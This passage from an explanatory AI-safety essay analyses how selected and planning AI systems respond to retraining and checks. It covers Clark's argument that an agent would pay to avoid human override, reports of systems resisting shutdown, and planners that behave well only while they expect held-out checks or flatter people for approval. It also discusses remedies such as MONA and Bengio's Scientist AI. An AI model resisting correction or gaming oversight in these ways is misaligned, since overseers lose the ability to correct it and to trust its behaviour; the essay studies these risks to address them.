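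Coordination also adds to speed. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents working at once had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, for a fluid under a smooth external force. According to Lo and Zhao, the agents shared partial results, built on the promising ones, and reached the solution in about 88 hours. OpenAI had set up this cooperation. People would worry more about agents that organised themselves, and METR saw some self-organisation in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach.

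Planners could also coordinate on restraint. Two companies' systems might agree to keep human check-ins and work out how each could verify that the other was complying. Selection would not produce such an agreement in advance.

### Being corrected

If the company decides its chatbot should end conversations sooner and retrains it, the selected chatbot does nothing to prevent this, because it has no plan to keep its old habits. Training may still replace one bad habit with another, as it did in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment. Users may also object, as they did when OpenAI removed GPT-4o.

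The planning chatbot's response to retraining depends on how far ahead its goal extends. If it plans only to prolong the present conversation, retraining next month won't interfere. But retraining could stop it from keeping people talking for years, so a chatbot with that goal has a reason to behave well while the company is watching or to encourage users to protest.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that this reason hardly depends on what the goal is. Suppose complete success is worth 100 to an agent, but there is a 5% chance that people will override it and leave it with nothing. Its expected value is 95, so it would give up as much as 5 to remove the risk. Clark assumes the agent regards its goal as settled and sees no value in people correcting its mistakes. An agent that is unsure whether it has the right goal may prefer to defer to people, because an override would be evidence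 about that goal. Clark also argues that a single agent aiming at human welfare could leave people with authority in name only.

Clark acknowledges that this reasoning gives the direction of an incentive but doesn't predict its strength. The agent might lose more than it gained by resisting, or never have an opportunity. Still, there is some evidence of resistance within a task. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which AI systems resisted being shut down before they had completed their objectives.

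### How the remedies change

Kenton and colleagues observe that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. People can therefore intervene in that process for the selected chatbot. The company can choose a better metric, such as whether users followed the advice and were glad of it a month later. It can also use held-out checks, which measure something that neither training nor product tests reward. Regulators can weaken competition so that a company loses fewer customers when it stops to make repairs.

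These remedies can work because no system is trying to get round them. They can still fail if a company keeps adjusting its model until it passes a held-out check. The check then becomes part of the selection, and the company may end up with a model that passes without being any better. OpenAI's promise to let behaviour problems block a launch depends on avoiding this.

A system that plans may anticipate a check. Suppose 90% of a company's candidate versions flatter users, and a held-out check catches 95% of those and passes all the others. About 31% of the versions that pass would then be flattering, and a second independent check of the same quality would reduce this to about 2%. But if the flattering versions can recognise both checks and plan to behave well during them, every version passes and the flattering share stays at 90%.

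This is an extreme case, because a real planner would recognise some checks and miss others. Random checks of ordinary conversations are harder to anticipate than a standard test. The planner's goal also matters. If the goal is a high score, a better metric may improve its behaviour at once, as the late version of o3 became more honest when it learned that its grader rewarded honesty. A planner with a goal that the metric doesn't measure may do well on the metric only while it expects people to look.

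Cohen, Kolt and colleagues conclude in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024) that tests are unlikely to reveal dangerous tendencies in sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. They therefore propose that governments prohibit developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to do so. This would be a poor way to deal with the selected chatbot, because better tests might be enough.

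*MONA* (2025) describes a less drastic remedy. Engineers train a system only on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The system can still learn to take the early steps of a long project if the overseer sees their value, but training doesn't reward it for a long strategy that the overseer can't follow. It may still learn to cheat in a single step, which is easier to deal with. Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest that if a company trained several models this way and kept the one whose users stayed longest, it would bring back some of the incentive that the method removes.

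Critch's two kinds of remedy, for the agents and for the competition between them, have counterparts in his story about a false alarm that starts a war. Engineers can make the detection systems more reliable. The countries also need a way to de-escalate, since a false alarm is so dangerous only because each country deters threats with threats. For companies, Critch says researchers still have to work out how much competitive pressure is tolerable in each industry, and what would convince the people involved that a new arrangement was more cooperative.

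Once systems plan, remedies must address both selection pressure and the systems' aims. A limit on how much companies may earn from long conversations would weaken selection for chatbots that prolong them and give companies less reason to build one that plans to do so. But a chatbot that already had this goal would look for another way to pursue it. Giving every chatbot good aims would still not stop companies from cutting back human oversight to keep up with their rivals.

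One reader of Critch's post objected that it directs attention to the wrong problems, because most of the danger comes from agents. This objection becomes stronger as AI systems plan further ahead, but it doesn't explain how good agents would escape the bargaining problems between their owners. Another reader thought Critch overestimated competition, since large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel. If that's right, structural remedies would be easier to carry out, because governments would have less competitive pressure to overcome.

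### An AI that predicts without pursuing goals

Another possibility is to build powerful AI that isn't an agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI", which estimates how likely a statement is to be true. They argue that an AI system is dangerous in the way an agent is only if it has intelligence, means of acting on the world, and goals. The Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it could do little except answer questions, and its training should keep it from developing goals.

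Most chatbots first learn to imitate human texts, including texts by people who want power or fear death. The Scientist AI would instead learn to explain why people wrote them. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The system takes this as evidence that the company said so, and has to work out separately whether the product is safe.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues also require "consequence-invariant" training, in which developers never reward or select a version of the system for the effects of its answers. Developers may not train it on users' approval. Nor may they choose between saved versions by measuring how accurate each one's predictions are after release, since a version could improve that figure by making people more predictable. The A/B tests that favoured flattering versions of GPT-4o would break this rule. The proposal therefore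 addresses selection as well as planning, at least inside the system.

The system might still become dangerous by accident, so the paper sets a limit on the probability of this:

probability of a dangerous system ≤ C × R

Training loss measures how far a system's predictions are from the ideal ones. At each level of loss, some share of the possible systems is dangerous. R is the largest of these shares, and C is the most that training can multiply any of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that R is one in a billion and C is 1,000. The probability that training produces a dangerous system is then at most one in a million.

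Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a system with a harmful goal would have to make many false predictions that fit together, and few possible systems would do so by chance. They expect C to be small because training never rewards harmful results. Nobody has measured either number for a working system. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement by LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, describes the argument as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

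If the assumptions hold, the proposal closes two routes. The predictor would not learn to flatter people for their approval, and it would be very unlikely to develop a secret plan. The predictor could also partly close a third route by checking other companies' agents. Before an agent installed a piece of software, for example, the predictor would estimate the probability of harm and block the installation if it was too high. But Bengio and colleagues say the predictor must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, and a company that wanted to move faster might leave it out.

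Checking actions one at a time would also work better against sudden disasters than against gradual loss of control. Suppose a government blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of causing a permanent loss of control. If 500 acts of delegation each carry an independent 0.2% chance, they all pass, but together they carry a 63% chance. Someone could probably detect this combined risk by asking the predictor about the whole series.

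A user could still turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent with a certain goal would do next and carrying out the answers. Someone could also use it to design a weapon or tailor propaganda. The safety argument for the predictor doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, agents that people build on top of it, or several predictors that influence one another. *AI Safety* therefore treats the Scientist AI as one layer of protection that needs partly independent checks alongside it.

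Selection could also return from outside training. Suppose five companies sell predictors and all follow the training rule, but customers prefer the one whose forecasts are most reassuring. That company grows, and the others close or copy its methods. The market has then selected a predictor for its effects, even though nobody did so during training.

Above all, an honest predictor would not stop companies and governments from delegating work to keep up with their rivals. They might even delegate more, since they would have better reasons to trust the predictor. A ministry could come to depend on accurate forecasts that none of its staff could check or replace. Bengio himself, according to Fortune (2026), calls the pressure to automate work "irresistible" and thinks even a safe method could be misused for political purposes. According to the 2025 proposal, laws and international treaties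 are also needed.

Companies would also have to want a system that doesn't act, although much of the AI they now sell does. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio argued that the predictor could become the basis of a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice, and think it may arrive too late because matching the leading models costs so much. If Bengio is right, the proposal would become much more competitive, but the safety of such agents would need a separate argument.

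### Planners that warn people

Planning could also help people stay in control. In the earlier example of product tests, the first round did too little damage for a survey to detect, but a planner with good aims could predict where the tests were heading and warn the company in the first week. In the example of the faulty evaluator, real growth was falling by the fifth generation while the evaluator's estimate was still improving. A planner that compared the two could have recognised the fault and asked for a new evaluator long before selection corrected the population.

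The selected chatbot might also produce warnings if training had rewarded them. But it would tend to give them in situations like those where training had rewarded them, which might not include a new kind of proxy failure.

A warning is useful only if the company can believe it and is willing to act on it. A planner aiming for approval might warn staff about minor faults to look conscientious, but say nothing about a fault that raised its own score. The company could also select against honest warnings without meaning to, if managers gave lower ratings to versions that kept criticising its favourite metric. In Critch's example of the automated chief executive, the board hears the warning and tells the system to carry on.

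A system must predict consequences to warn about them, but it doesn't need to act on goals of its own. A company could ask a Scientist AI what would happen if the company released the winner of every A/B test for the next three years. But the company would have to think of the question, whereas a planner with good aims might raise the problem without being asked.
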